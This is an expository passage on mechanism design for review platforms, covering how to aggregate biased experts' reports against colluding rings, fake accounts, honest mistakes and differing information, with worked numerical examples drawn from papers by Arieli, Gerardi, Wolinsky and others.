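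Groups can sometimes help by abandoning a bad equilibrium together. *Aggregation of Antagonistic Contingent Preferences* (2024) gives the example of residents who all vote to accept a proposal regardless of what they know. This is an equilibrium because no single vote matters, but residents who would prefer to use their information could abandon it together. *The Wisdom of Strategic Voting* (2023) found that the equilibria no group would want to leave almost always produce the decision an informed majority would make. The 2024 paper shows that this can fail when voters want opposite things. Unless the larger camp exceeds a certain share of the electorate, some group will have a reason to deviate from any pattern of voting. The argument also doesn't help with marketers, because they prefer the dishonest equilibrium.

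### Rings and fake accounts

Majority voting protects the user only against people who lie separately. The Amazon sellers who bought reviews recruited in groups with thousands of members. One person can also open several accounts, and someone who controls two of three accounts decides every majority vote. Security researchers call one party's use of many false identities a Sybil attack. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) showed that such attacks are always possible without a central authority to certify identities, except under unrealistic assumptions.

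Arieli and colleagues therefore require more than an ordinary equilibrium. A rule is *k-resilient* if no group of up to k experts can lie together so that every member gains. It is *strongly* k-resilient if no such group can lie together so that even one member gains, even if the others lose. With k = 1, both definitions reduce to the ordinary condition that no single expert gains by lying. Abraham and colleagues had used the same two definitions to study how private communication can replace a mediator.

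The right version depends on how the group holds together. The ordinary version fits people who join a ring only if they benefit from the lie itself. If members can bribe each other, one who loses from the lie may still take part for a share of another's gain. The strong version prevents this because no member can gain from the lie, which leaves nothing to share. It also rules out some harmless cases, in which one member gains less than another loses. Arieli and colleagues left open whether their results extend to the condition in between, that no ring can raise its members' total payoff.

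If k is less than half the number of experts, majority voting satisfies both versions. With five experts and rings of two, three honest reports always remain, so the platform still learns the state. The experts' wishes matter only once a ring can include half of them.

### Four experts, any two of whom may collude

The paper's example has four experts and two states. Experts 1, 2 and 3 want no purchase in state 2, and experts 2, 3 and 4 want a purchase in state 1. Expert 1's preference in state 1 and expert 4's in state 2 are not given, so we can complete the example by making expert 1 a rival and expert 4 a marketer.

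| | Wants in state 1 | Wants in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | No purchase | No purchase |
| Experts 2 and 3 | Purchase | No purchase |
| Expert 4 | Purchase | Purchase |

Suppose experts 1 and 2 report state 1, while experts 3 and 4 report state 2. Let q be the probability that the platform recommends buying when this happens. The disagreement has two possible explanations.

- The state is 1, and experts 3 and 4 are lying. Both want a purchase, and honesty would have given them r(1). The lie fails to pay only if r(1) ≥ q.
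- The state is 2, and experts 1 and 2 are lying. Both want no purchase, and honesty would have given them r(2). The lie fails to pay only if q ≥ r(2).

The platform cannot tell these cases apart, so it has to use the same q for both, which gives r(1) ≥ q ≥ r(2). Any rule that withstands colluding pairs must therefore recommend buying at least as often in state 1 as in state 2.

This is also enough to satisfy the experts' incentives. The platform can follow any report that three or more experts share and, when they split two against two, recommend buying with a probability halfway between r(1) and r(2). Any pair contains at least one of experts 2, 3 and 4, who does not want to lower the chance of a purchase in state 1, and at least one of experts 1, 2 and 3, who does not want to raise it in state 2. So in either state, every pair has a member who would refuse to join the lie.

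What this costs the user depends on the user's own wishes. Suppose the two states are equally likely, the right choice is worth 1 and the wrong choice 0, and the user wants to buy only in state 2. User welfare is then

½ · [1 − r(1)] + ½ · r(2) = ½ + ½ · [r(2) − r(1)].

If the experts act alone, the platform can set r(1) = 0 and r(2) = 1, and the user gets 1. If pairs can collude, r(2) cannot exceed r(1), so the user gets at most ½, no better than guessing. If the user instead wants to buy only in state 1, as experts 2 and 3 do, the ideal rule has r(1) = 1 and r(2) = 0. This rule satisfies the constraint, so collusion does not reduce the user's payoff.

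The strong version is much more restrictive here. Suppose experts 1 and 2 report state 2 while experts 3 and 4 report state 1. If the state is really 1, the liars are expert 1 (the rival), who gains from any fall in the chance of a purchase, and expert 2, who gains from any rise. For neither to gain, the purchase probability must be exactly r(1). If the state is really 2, the liars are expert 3 and expert 4 (the marketer), who also want opposite things, so the probability must be exactly r(2). This requires r(1) = r(2), so the possibility of bribes leaves the user with no information, even when experts 2 and 3 agree with the user completely.

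### The test for any number of experts

The same reasoning covers any list of experts and states. For two states A and B, k-resilience requires r(A) ≥ r(B) if the experts could send a set of reports that has both of the following explanations: the state is A and a ring that wants a purchase is lying, or the state is B and a ring that wants no purchase is lying. Nobody can report both A and B, so every expert must belong to at least one of the two suspected rings. Such a set of reports exists exactly when

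- k is at least half the number of experts;
- every expert wants a purchase in A, or wants none in B, or both;
- at most k experts do not want a purchase in A;
- at most k experts do not want to prevent a purchase in B.

An indifferent expert counts as not wanting the outcome. When there are two experts and each acts alone, the test reduces to the condition for pairs in the previous section.

The platform can therefore check each pair of states by counting, without listing the possible rings. Thirty experts can form more than 600 million rings of up to fifteen people, but ten states have only 90 ordered pairs. In general, m states give on the order of m² inequalities, each requiring one state's probability to be at least another's. Arieli and colleagues proved that a rule is k-resilient and obeyed exactly when it satisfies these inequalities and gives the user at least the no-information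 payoff. A similar test works for the strong version.

User welfare is a weighted sum of the probabilities r(1), r(2) and so on, and each constraint is a linear inequality, so finding the best rule for the user is a linear programming problem. Standard software solves it quickly. Finding the best rule for any one expert takes the same effort.

The platform still has to decide how to respond to conflicting reports. A complete table of responses would be too large, since twenty experts and ten states allow 10²⁰ combinations of reports, but the platform can work out each response as needed. It first lists the states that could be true if a ring of at most k experts who all want a purchase were lying. The recommendation probability must not exceed r in any of these states. It then lists the states that could be true if a ring that wants to prevent a purchase were lying, and the probability must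 not fall below r in any of those. As with two experts, the platform chooses the value halfway between these limits, or does the opposite of what the ring wants if only one kind of ring could be responsible.

In the six-state example, where all the experts want the same thing, the test gives the following results for three or more experts.

| Largest possible ring | User's best average payoff |
|---|---|
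| Fewer than half of the experts | 10/6, the same as knowing the state |
| At least half, but not everyone | 7/6, the same as with two experts acting alone |
| Everyone | 1, the same as with no advice |

If the largest group that can collude includes at least half of the experts but not all of them, its size makes no difference. A hundred like-minded experts are exactly as useful to this user as two who act alone, whether any fifty or any ninety-nine of them may collude.

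### Three marketers and the unanimity rule

Majority voting among three marketers fails if two of them collude, because they can outvote the third on every bad product. The platform can prevent this by recommending a product only when all three say "good". Two marketers who lie about a bad product then gain nothing, since the third still says "bad", and no marketer wants to block a good product. The ideal rule, worth 0.5 to the user, therefore still works when any two collude. It also satisfies the strong version, since no member of a pair can gain. If all three collude, they can sell every bad product under any rule that separates good products from bad ones. With n marketers, requiring unanimity works against colluding groups of up to n − 1.

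Unanimity works here only because every expert is biased in the same direction. If one of the three is a rival, the rival can veto every good product. Changing the rule does not help if pairs can collude. When two marketers say "good" and the rival says "bad", the marketers may be lying about a bad product or the rival may be lying about a good one, so the test forces r(good) = r(bad).

With a larger mix of marketers and rivals, the platform can use the ideal rule if and only if one of the two camps has more than k members. Suppose there are three marketers and one rival, and any two experts may lie together. The platform can then recommend buying when at least three experts say "good". The rival alone cannot bring the count for a good product below three, and two marketers cannot raise the count for a bad product to three. The user is better off with a lopsided panel than with a balanced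 one, provided that the platform knows which camp is larger.

One expert who wants what the user wants protects against collusion better than any number of marketers. Suppose a technician who wants only good products sold replaces one of the three marketers. Unanimity then withstands collusion by all three experts under the ordinary definition, because the technician would not join. The platform must know that the other two are marketers, but it does not have to know which expert is the technician. *Eliciting information from a committee* (Zapechelnyuk, 2013) shows that when a whole committee can collude, full disclosure is possible, under fairly general conditions, if and only if its outcome is Pareto undominated for the members, meaning that no alternative would make some of them better off and none worse off. Three marketers would all rather sell the bad products too, but a technician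 would not, unless the marketers paid the technician to go along.

### Giving colluders a reason to betray each other

Members of a ring also have to trust each other. *Strengthening Nash Equilibria* (Geffner and Tennenholtz, 2023) shows how distrust can deter collusion, using an example of three pirates who share 300 coins. If they all cooperate, each gets 100. If exactly two defect, they overpower the third and take 150 each, so any two pirates gain by defecting together. The example then adds an option to betray. A pirate who betrays a defecting partner gets all 300 coins, but if both betray, the third pirate gets everything. Each member of a pair that agrees to defect would now do better by betraying the other.

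Geffner and Tennenholtz prove that a designer can add options like this to any game with bounded payoffs and any equilibrium of it. No group can then depart from that equilibrium in a way that benefits every member and leaves none of them wanting to betray the rest. If the players' private information is independent, the chosen equilibrium is also at least as good for everyone as any other equilibrium of the enlarged game. That would also deal with coordinated lying. Nobody uses the added options in the chosen equilibrium, so Geffner and Tennenholtz suggest that a designer could bluff about having them.

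The natural equivalent for a review platform is to reward a reviewer who exposes a ring and penalize the other members. This goes beyond the model, in which the platform can only make recommendations. It also assumes that the ring consists of different people, since someone who runs ten accounts has no accomplice who could report them.

### If the platform does not know what the experts want

Majority voting works against any ring of fewer than half of the experts, whatever its motives, so the platform doesn't need the test in that case. If half or more may collude, the platform must know what each expert wants in each state, as the test requires. For example, suppose two of four experts may collude and the platform has to allow for every possible motive. It must then satisfy r(1) ≥ r(2) for one set of motives and r(2) ≥ r(1) for the opposite set, so r(1) = r(2) and its advice is worthless.

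Guo and Kong (2024), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, study a version of this problem in which the honest experts may also be mistaken. Up to k experts, like sports judges bribed to raise or lower a score, can see everyone else's reports, collude and say anything, while the rest honestly report "high" or "low". The aim is to forecast which of two states is true with a method that holds up under the worst possible correlation between the experts' information and the worst possible lies. If forecasting error counts in proportion to its size, the best method is to discard the k highest and k lowest reports and average the others. With ten reports, seven "high" and three "low", and k = 2, five "high" and one "low" remain, so the forecast is 5/6.

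If the honest experts all know the state, the trimmed average is the same as a majority vote. With five reports and two liars, trimming leaves one report, which is always honest. If honest experts can be mistaken, the result holds only when the share of liars is small enough, and the limit depends on how informative the honest reports are. A share γ of liars adds an error of order γ/(1 − 2γ) regardless of the total number of experts, so ten liars among a hundred do as much harm as one among ten. The guarantee disappears as γ approaches one half. Guo and Kong assume that honest experts stay honest rather than giving them a reason to, so the incentive problem has to be solved separately.

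Experts can also report their own preferences. In *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (Schoenebeck and Tao, 2021), a university department votes on whether to hire a candidate of uncertain quality. Some members always want to hire, some never do, and the others want to hire only a good candidate. Each member reports what they observed and which camp they belong to, and predicts the others' answers. The mechanism then picks the option that most members would want if they knew the candidate's quality. Fewer than half would want to change that result, and their lies can only move it away from what they want, so no group can gain by lying. The members need to know how large each camp is, though not who belongs to it. The paper proves that if the proportions are uncertain, no mechanism of this kind is both truthful and reliable. Unlike a review platform, the mechanism serves the people who report, so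 if most of them were marketers, it would choose the option that makes a sale.

Recent work on ordinary majority votes also considers limits on the size of colluding groups. Voters with opposed interests may have no equilibrium that withstands groups of every size, but *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (2025) points out that more good equilibria exist if only smaller groups can form. *Aggregating Information and Preferences with Bounded-Size Deviations* (2025) calculates the largest share of voters who can collude before the vote stops producing the informed majority's choice. That share depends on the balance between the two camps and on how good the voters' information is.

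### If the platform cannot count people

Both k and the number of experts are counts of people, but a platform sees accounts. Suppose opening another account costs nothing, and the platform wants a rule under which nobody gains by doing so and nobody regrets having voted. Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, show that such a rule can respond only to which opinions are present, not to how many people hold them. If adding a second vote identical to their own improved the result for someone, they would gain from a fake account. If it made the result worse for them, a real person with the same opinion would do better to abstain. The extra vote must therefore change nothing, so a thousand reviews saying "good" and one saying "bad" count the same as one of each.

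Such a rule can treat the two options alike only if it uses randomness. In *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, Conitzer characterised all the randomised rules that treat options alike and that voters cannot manipulate by creating free fake accounts. With two options, the most responsive of these rules picks an option if everyone supports it and otherwise tosses a coin.

A review platform can treat "buy" and "do not buy" reports differently. For a yes-or-no choice, it can recommend a product only if every account supports it, or recommend it if any account does. If support must be unanimous, marketers gain nothing from extra accounts, and one honest report from outside their group is enough to stop a bad product from being recommended. But a rival with a single account can block every recommendation. If one supporting account is enough, a rival can do no harm, but a marketer with a single account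 can get any product recommended. Neither rule is safe for a platform open to both marketers and rivals.

This changes when fake accounts cost something. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, suppose that each voter has one free vote and pays c for each additional one, where c is a fraction of what the voter gains from getting their way. If both options have some support, the best safe rule picks the option with more votes with probability ½ + c × (its lead in votes), up to a maximum of 1. An extra vote then raises a voter's chance of winning by at most c, so its expected benefit never exceeds its cost. With c = 0.15, the leading option has a 65% chance of winning a three-to-two vote and always wins a five-to-one vote. As the number of voters grows, close votes become rare, and the rule almost always picks the majority's choice.

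The smaller c is, the larger the lead an option needs to be sure of winning. If a recommendation is worth $1,000 to a seller and a convincing fake review costs $10, c is 0.01 and the option needs a lead of 50 votes. If the recommendation is worth $10,000, the option needs a lead of 500. Popular products are therefore the hardest to protect in this way.

A group that shares the cost of fake accounts weakens the protection further. With two votes on each side and c = 0.15, the two voters on one side can each add a fake vote, raising their chance of winning from 50% to 80% at a cost of 0.15 each. To prevent this, the rule must respond less to each additional vote as the number of voters on a side grows. With c = 0.1 and a vote of 200 to 100, the best rule that is safe against individuals always picks the leader, while the best rule that is safe against groups does so only about 57% of the time.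 Wagman and Conitzer show that, also at c = 0.1, the group-safe rule picks the minority's option at least 40% of the time in very large votes if each side has between a third and two thirds of the support.

*On Sybil-proof Mechanisms* (2024) shows, in a setting with bidders, that a platform gains nothing by tolerating fake accounts and designing its formula around them. The paper extends the revelation principle to show that if a mechanism that treats all participants alike achieves a goal while bidders use fake identities, then a direct mechanism can achieve the same goal without giving anyone a reason to use them.

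Given these results, a platform has to make accounts expensive or tie them to real people. Douceur's theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes there is no central authority, and a platform can act as one. Expedia partly does both by requiring reviewers to have booked the hotel. How well working sites detect the fake accounts that get past such rules is a practical question.

### If the user has more than two options

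If fewer than half of the experts collude, majority voting reveals the state however many options the user has. More options do make obedience harder to satisfy, as the warranty example showed. When half or more of the experts collude, the compact test no longer works.

With two options, an expert in a given state cares only whether the chance of a purchase goes up or down. A ring whose members want the same change adds one inequality, and a ring whose members disagree is harmless. With a warranty as a third option, each lie leads to a different mixture of three outcomes, and the members may rank these mixtures differently. The rule then has to ensure that at least one member does not gain, without specifying which one. These either-or conditions do not fit into a single linear program. The strong version avoids this problem by requiring that no member gains, but it needs a separate inequality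 for every member of every possible ring and every lie the ring could tell.

The definitions carry over. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023) defines k-resilience for games in which each player tells a mediator what they know and receives a suggested action, and members of a group may pool their information. A similar short list of inequalities for games with more options would be valuable, because extra options can also let a platform achieve more. Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz showed in *The Value of Mediation in Long Cheap Talk* (2023) that in some games with three or more options, a mediator leaves both the expert and the user better off than even a conversation of many rounds could.

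## Experts whose information is incomplete or mistaken

The rules that withstand collusion assume that every expert knows whether the product is good. If experts can make mistakes, a strict rule rejects some good products because of honest errors, and the experts' incentives to report honestly also change.

Suppose each of three marketers forms an impression of the product that is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. The product is good or bad with equal probability, and the user has the usual payoffs of +1 for a good purchase and −3 for a bad one. If all three report honestly, the platform gets these results:

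| The platform recommends buying if | Good products recommended | Bad products recommended | User welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least one expert says "good" | 99.9% | 27.1% | 0.09 |
| at least two say "good" | 97.2% | 2.8% | 0.44 |
| all three say "good" | 72.9% | 0.1% | 0.36 |

The unanimity rule prevents any two marketers from getting a bad product recommended on their own, but it also rejects more than a quarter of good products. With ten equally accurate experts, it would reject about 65% of them. If two of the three experts collude and always say "good", the user loses 1 on average under the majority rule. Under unanimity, the third expert decides, and the user gains 0.30 on average. On these figures, unanimity is the better rule only if the chance of such collusion exceeds about 6%.

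Mistakes also take away the marketers' reason to be honest. A marketer who knew that a product was bad also knew that the other two would report it, so a lie changed nothing. When a marketer has a poor impression, there is now a 9% chance that both of the others liked the product. Saying "good" wins the sale in those cases and never loses one. All three marketers will therefore always say "good", and the user learns nothing. Majority voting fails for the same reason. To get honest reports from marketers who make mistakes, the platform has to make them lose something by lying.

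### Checking one expert against the rest

Gerardi, McLean and Postlewaite (2008), in *Aggregation of Expert Opinions*, designed a scheme that does this without money. In their example, a commander asks field officers whether the enemy is weak enough to attack, knowing that some would exaggerate the enemy's strength to avoid a battle. On a review platform, the scheme would work as follows.

1. Each expert reports whether the product is good or bad, and which recommendation they would like in either case.
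2. With probability 1 − e, the platform recommends whatever the majority's view of the product implies for the user.
3. With probability e, the platform picks one expert at random and compares that expert's report with the majority's.
4. If the two match, the platform makes the recommendation that this expert wants. If they differ, it tosses a coin.

Experts who agree with the majority are rewarded by getting their own way. Experts who judge the same product tend to reach the same view, so an expert who expects the others to be honest is most likely to earn the reward by being honest too.

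To see how large e must be, suppose there are five experts who are each right 90% of the time. Each is a marketer or a rival, and gains 1 from the outcome they want and 0 from the other. Suppose a marketer has a poor impression but is tempted to say "good".

- If the platform runs no check, the lie matters only when the other four experts split evenly, which has probability 6 × 0.9² × 0.1² = 0.0486. In that case the lie wins a sale.
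- If the platform checks this marketer, an honest "bad" matches the majority with probability 0.902 and a false "good" with probability 0.147. A match is worth 1 and a coin toss ½, so honesty is worth half the difference, or 0.378.
- If the platform checks somebody else, the lie makes no difference on average. It can change the majority only when the other four are evenly split, and the expert under scrutiny is then equally likely to be on either side.

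The chance that the platform checks this particular marketer is e/5, so honesty pays if

(e/5) × 0.378 ≥ (1 − e) × 0.0486,

which requires e to be at least 0.39. A rival with a good impression faces the same calculation in reverse.

Running a check 39% of the time greatly reduces user welfare. Honest majority voting would give the user 0.48, but the checks reduce this to 0.06 with three marketers and two rivals. With five marketers, user welfare falls to −0.08 because the platform recommends nearly every product it checks. The commander in the original example decides whether to attack, but a platform only advises, and its user would ignore the advice in this case.

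The cost falls quickly as the experts become more accurate or more numerous. The last column shows the worst case for this user, in which every expert is a marketer.

| Experts | Accuracy of each | Chance that one expert is pivotal | Smallest e | User welfare, honest majority vote | User welfare with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 4.9% | 39% | 0.48 | −0.08 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.06% | 0.6% | 0.50 | 0.49 |
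| 11 | 90% | 0.15% | 3.9% | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 21 | 90% | 0.0006% | 0.03% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

More accurate experts rarely split evenly, so a lie rarely changes the result and a small reward is enough to deter it. Adding experts makes the platform less likely to check any one of them, which weakens the reward, but it also makes each expert less likely to change the decision. Gerardi and colleagues prove that the second effect outweighs the first, because an expert's influence on the decision shrinks faster than the number of experts grows. With enough experts, the platform can come as close as it likes to the decision it would make if every expert were honest.

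Comparing reports with the majority is too crude when one answer is much more likely from the start. Suppose 90% of products are good and each of many experts is right 80% of the time. An expert with a poor impression still thinks the product is 69% likely to be good, expects the majority to say so, and has the better chance of matching it by saying "good". Gerardi and colleagues deal with this by making the chance of the reward depend on what the expert said as well as on what the platform concludes. For an expert who cares equally about the outcome in both cases, their formula gives these chances:

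| | Platform concludes "good" | Platform concludes "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Expert reported "good" | almost 100% | 3% |
| Expert reported "bad" | 91% | 41% |

An expert with a poor impression gets the reward 76% of the time by admitting it and 70% of the time by hiding it. An expert who gives an unpopular report loses little if it turns out wrong and gains much more if it turns out right. Platforms that pay reviewers money for agreeing with one another need a similar correction.

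### What the platform does and does not need to know

The two-expert and collusion results require the platform to know what each expert wants in each state. This scheme does not, because the experts report what they want. They have no reason to lie, since their answer matters only if the platform checks them and gives them what they asked for. Experts also don't need to know anything about one another's motives. Battaglini extended his work on several attributes to experts with imperfect information, but that extension still requires everyone to know the experts' biases.

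The platform needs a rough idea of how accurate its least accurate expert is, since that determines e. It can choose a higher e to be safe, which still keeps the experts honest but leaves the user worse off. The proofs also assume that every expert has a definite preference in each state, so each expert always gains something from getting their way.

The scheme makes honesty strictly better than lying if the others are honest and e is above the minimum. But the same checks strengthen a bad equilibrium. If five marketers call every product good, one who admits to a poor impression disagrees with the majority and risks a coin toss in place of a certain sale. The marketers prefer this equilibrium to the honest one. Gerardi and colleagues acknowledge the problem in their example, where all the officers might report a strong enemy, and leave open whether a more elaborate scheme could remove such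 equilibria.

They argue that the scheme resists small groups, because a group of less than half the experts is unlikely to change the majority when information is accurate. But a small group can still gain by colluding. In the example with five experts, suppose two marketers share their opinions and find that one liked the product and the other did not. If they report honestly, exactly one of them will match the majority. If they both say "good", each matches it 63.5% of the time, and the product is also more likely to sell. No value of e deters this pair, although such disagreements become rare as accuracy improves.

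The platform must also run the lottery as promised, even though it knows from the experts' honest reports which recommendation is best for the user and the lottery will sometimes pick a different one. Gerardi and colleagues suggest that a decision-maker who faces a series of similar decisions might do this to protect its reputation, but they do not model that case. Their suggestion fits a platform that rates thousands of products.

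Finally, these mechanisms take the experts' information as given. Because one report hardly ever changes the result, a reviewer has little reason to lie, but also little reason to spend a weekend testing a product.

### When each expert knows something different

Experts' reports can be checked against each other because the experts judge the same thing. If each reviewer tests a different feature, a report that the battery is poor cannot confirm or contradict a report that the lens is good. For experts in this situation who share a bias, Wolinsky (1999), in *Eliciting Information From Multiple Experts*, studied how much the decision-maker can learn by changing who talks to whom.

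Suppose six critics each test one feature of a camera, and each feature works with probability ½, independently of the rest. The user's payoff from buying is the number of working features minus 3.1, and the critics' payoff is that number minus 4.2. Not buying gives everyone 0. The user therefore wants to buy any camera with at least four working features, while the critics want the user to buy only if five or six features work. Without information, the user does not buy.

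If the critics report separately and the user then decides, the user learns nothing. Suppose the user planned to buy after four favourable reports. A critic whose feature works would reason that their report matters only if exactly three of the other five features work. The critics would rather the user did not buy a camera with only four working features, so every critic reports a fault. Cabau and Li (2022), in *Verifiability and effective persuasion*, restate Wolinsky's model and prove that no other plan by the user does better, as long as the experts' bias outweighs one extra piece of good news, as it does here.

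Letting critics confer helps because those who pool their findings no longer have to guess what the others in their group know. *Learning from Experts* (Valsecchi, 2008) describes Wolinsky's arrangement, in which the decision-maker divides the experts into groups, members talk only within their group, and each group sends one report. If all six critics confer, they act as one expert and recommend the camera when at least five features work.

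Two groups of three do better for the user. Suppose the user buys only if both groups say "yes". A group's answer then matters only when the other group has said "yes". In equilibrium, each group says "yes" if at least two of its own features work, because a group that has said "yes" has 2.25 working features on average, and 2 + 2.25 is just above the threshold of 4.2. The critics therefore approve some cameras with only four working features, which they would have rejected if they had all met together. A user who hears one "yes" and one "no" expects three working features and is right not to buy.

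A platform can do better still by committing to a rule that recommends every camera with at least four favourable reports, and also recommends buying with probability 5/8 when all six critics report faults. A critic whose feature works now has two cases to weigh before reporting a false fault.

- If exactly three of the other five features work, the lie prevents a purchase that the critics dislike by 0.2. This has probability 10/32.
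- If none of the others works, the lie makes the reports unanimous and may lead to the purchase of a camera with only one working feature, which costs the critic 3.2. This has probability 1/32, and the purchase follows with probability 5/8.

The two effects are equal, so the critic has no reason to lie.

| Arrangement | When the user buys | User welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Critics report separately, user decides | never | 0 |
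| All six confer | at least five features work | 0.22 |
| Two groups of three confer | at least two features work in each group | 0.35 |
| Platform commits to a rule | at least four work, or sometimes when none does | 0.40 |
| User knows everything | at least four features work | 0.43 |

Wolinsky found that experts who confer in subgroups can reveal more than a meeting of all the experts, and that a decision-maker who commits to a rule in advance can sometimes get the ideal outcome in every state but one. On a platform, such a rule requires keeping the reports private, because no user would buy a camera after reading six reports of faults, even if the rule recommended it.

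The order of reporting can matter too when experts are uncertain. Valsecchi cites a 1993 study by Austen-Smith in which two biased experts with imperfect information revealed more when they reported in turn than at the same time.

The right kind of evidence can replace all of these arrangements. In Wolinsky's model, an expert can prove only findings that go against the shared bias, so a strict critic could prove that a feature works but not that it is faulty. Cabau and Li reverse this assumption. If critics can prove faults, those who find one will show it, and those whose feature works have nothing to show. The user can then buy when there are at most two proven faults, which gives the full 0.43. For reviews, this suggests asking strict critics to document defects and enthusiasts to document merits, because people readily supply proof of what they want others to believe.

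*Divide and Confer* (Best, Quigley and colleagues, 2025) shows that adding more experts of this kind does not solve the problem. Its experts lean towards a purchase, and the total amount of information stays the same however many experts share it. In the paper's example, a product's value has two components, each equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, and each of two experts learns one of them. The user's payoff from buying is the sum of the components, and the experts' payoff is that sum plus 3, so they always want a sale. A single expert who knew both components would be useless to the user. When each expert knows only one, the platform can recommend buying always if the reported sum is 0, one time in three if it is positive, and never if it is negative. An expert who exaggerates may then push the sum past 0 and reduce the chance of a sale. The user's expected payoff is 4/27, or about 0.15, compared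 with 0.44 under full information.

With a very large number of experts, the best rule takes a similar form. The platform recommends products whose reported value is moderately high and rejects those whose reported value is extremely high. Rejecting the apparently best products hurts the user when it happens, but honest reports rarely produce such high totals, and exaggeration makes them relatively much more likely. The critics' camera rule uses the same device in the other direction. Best and colleagues prove that the user's loss does not vanish as the number of experts grows. It does vanish in Gerardi and colleagues' setting, because every extra expert there adds information about the same question, so each one becomes dispensable. A platform that can choose who reviews what therefore has a reason to have several people test the same features.

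### Rings whose members have seen different things

The collusion test from the previous section classifies experts by what they want in each state. Arieli and colleagues extend it to experts with different information under a condition they call *k-separability*. This condition requires that, for every combination of signals the experts may have received, each expert prefers the same option whichever group of up to k experts they belong to.

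Their counterexample shows how the condition can fail. Each of five experts sees a good or a bad sign with equal probability, and all of them want the user to buy exactly when most of the five signs are good. Suppose experts 1, 2 and 3 have seen bad signs and experts 4 and 5 good ones. If expert 1 joins experts 2 and 3, the three know that most signs are bad, so expert 1 wants to prevent a purchase. If expert 1 joins experts 4 and 5, the three know of two good signs and one bad, so the chance that most signs are good is 3/4 and expert 1 wants a purchase. The platform cannot count expert 1 on either side, because what expert 1 wants depends on which experts they join.

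Marketers and rivals always satisfy the condition, since nothing they learn changes what they want. When the condition holds, the method works as before, with each possible combination of signals taking the place of a state. The number of combinations is manageable if experts nearly always see the same thing, but thirty experts who can each independently receive a good or a bad signal produce more than a billion. Arieli and colleagues leave open whether an efficient method exists without k-separability.

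The extended test is also severe, because it compares complete combinations of signals and so excludes any lie that would benefit the liars if they knew what everybody had seen. When marketers err independently, no useful rule passes the test. Any combination of signals can occur, so two combinations that differ only in one marketer's signal must give the same chance of a recommendation. Otherwise that marketer would always report the signal with the higher chance. Since we can get from any combination to any other by changing one signal at a time, every combination must give the same chance of a recommendation. Gerardi and colleagues avoid this result because their checks only have to make lying unprofitable on average for a marketer who has a poor impression and does not know what the others saw.

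### Experts who like to be followed

*Motives and Implementation* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 1998) shows that reviewers can leave the user badly advised even when they have no stake in the sale and only want the user to choose well. In its model, an odd number of experts, at least three, each receive a signal that is right with the same probability, and the two states are equally likely.

Suppose five such experts are each right 90% of the time. If they all report honestly, the majority is right 99.1% of the time. But if two of them always say "good" and two always say "bad", the fifth decides alone, and the decision is right 90% of the time. None of the four can improve it by switching to honesty, because when two equally accurate experts disagree, each is equally likely to be right. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every mechanism has an equilibrium of this kind, in which the decision is no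 more reliable than a single expert's.

In an extended model, each expert also wants the final decision to match their own recommendation. Under simple majority voting, this makes matters worse, because an expert who says "bad" when everyone else always says "good" ends up on the losing side. But under a different procedure, the same desire removes the bad equilibria.

1. The platform names one expert as the controller. Each of the others secretly recommends buying or not buying. At the same time, the controller chooses an even number of them, possibly none, whose recommendations will count.
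2. The platform tells the controller how many of those experts recommended buying, but not who they were.
3. The controller adds a recommendation, and the majority of the counted recommendations, including the controller's, decides.

In the only equilibrium, everybody is honest and the controller counts everyone. The controller can exclude experts whose answers are misleading, and never has to choose between the right decision and being on the winning side. If the votes are tied, the controller's recommendation decides. Otherwise, the controller can join the majority without affecting the result. An expert who always gives the same answer could switch to honesty without harming the decision, and would agree with it more often. The same is true of an expert whose vote does not count. If the controller could see how each expert voted, bad equilibria would return, because the controller could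 treat the same vote differently depending on who cast it.

The procedure works if experts want both the right decision and one that agrees with their own recommendations, however they weigh the two. Wanting agreement alone is not enough, because if all the experts reversed their answers, calling good products bad and bad ones good, they would agree with the final decision just as often. The result also doesn't cover marketers, since the proof relies on experts who want the right decision.

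A lottery is another possible remedy. Glazer and Rubinstein discuss a scheme by Abreu and Matsushima that usually follows the majority but occasionally follows one expert chosen at random. They object that the decision could contradict what all but one of the experts observed and reported. The random checks in Gerardi and colleagues' scheme have the same drawback.

The impossibility result depends on symmetry, which makes a second opinion worthless when added to a first. If one state is slightly more likely than the other, the second opinion has some value, and Glazer and Rubinstein give a procedure for two public-spirited experts that has no bad equilibrium. But they argue that forming an honest opinion also takes effort. If one more careful review improves the decision too little to justify the reviewer's effort, the bad equilibria return even without symmetry.

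## Limiting what an expert knows

A platform that controls what its reviewers see can make honest reporting easier to secure by withholding the right information, although gaps in experts' knowledge made it harder in the cases covered so far. *Optimal Information Design in Sender-Receiver Cheap Talk Interactions* (Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz, 2024) begins with an art dealer whose piece is equally likely to be an original, a convincing fake or an obvious fake, which an art expert would spot. If there is no sale, the dealer and the buyer both get a payoff of 0.

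| Piece | Dealer's payoff from a sale | Buyer's payoff from a sale |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 |
| Convincing fake | 1 | −5 |
| Obvious fake | −5 | −5 |

The dealer gladly sells a convincing fake but not an obvious one, which would probably come to light and ruin the dealer's reputation.

A dealer who can tell all three apart never makes a sale. The dealer will describe originals and convincing fakes alike in the words most likely to lead to a sale. A buyer who hears those words is at least as likely to be offered a fake as an original, so buying loses at least 2 on average, since (1 − 5)/2 = −2. The buyer therefore doesn't buy, and both get 0.

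Now suppose the dealer knows whether the piece is a fake but not how good a fake it is. The dealer then can't tell the fakes that are profitable to sell from those that would lose money, and selling a fake yields (1 − 5)/2 = −2 on average. The dealer would rather keep a fake and has no reason to call it an original. The buyer can therefore believe the dealer and buys only originals, and each side gets 1/3 on average.

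### Finding the right filter

An information filter turns the true state into a signal, and the expert sees only the signal. When the user can only buy or not buy, the user either ignores the expert or does what the expert wants given the signal. A filter therefore needs only two signals, one that makes the expert want the user to buy and one that makes the expert want the user not to. We can describe the filter by r(state), the probability that the expert sees the "buy" signal in that state.

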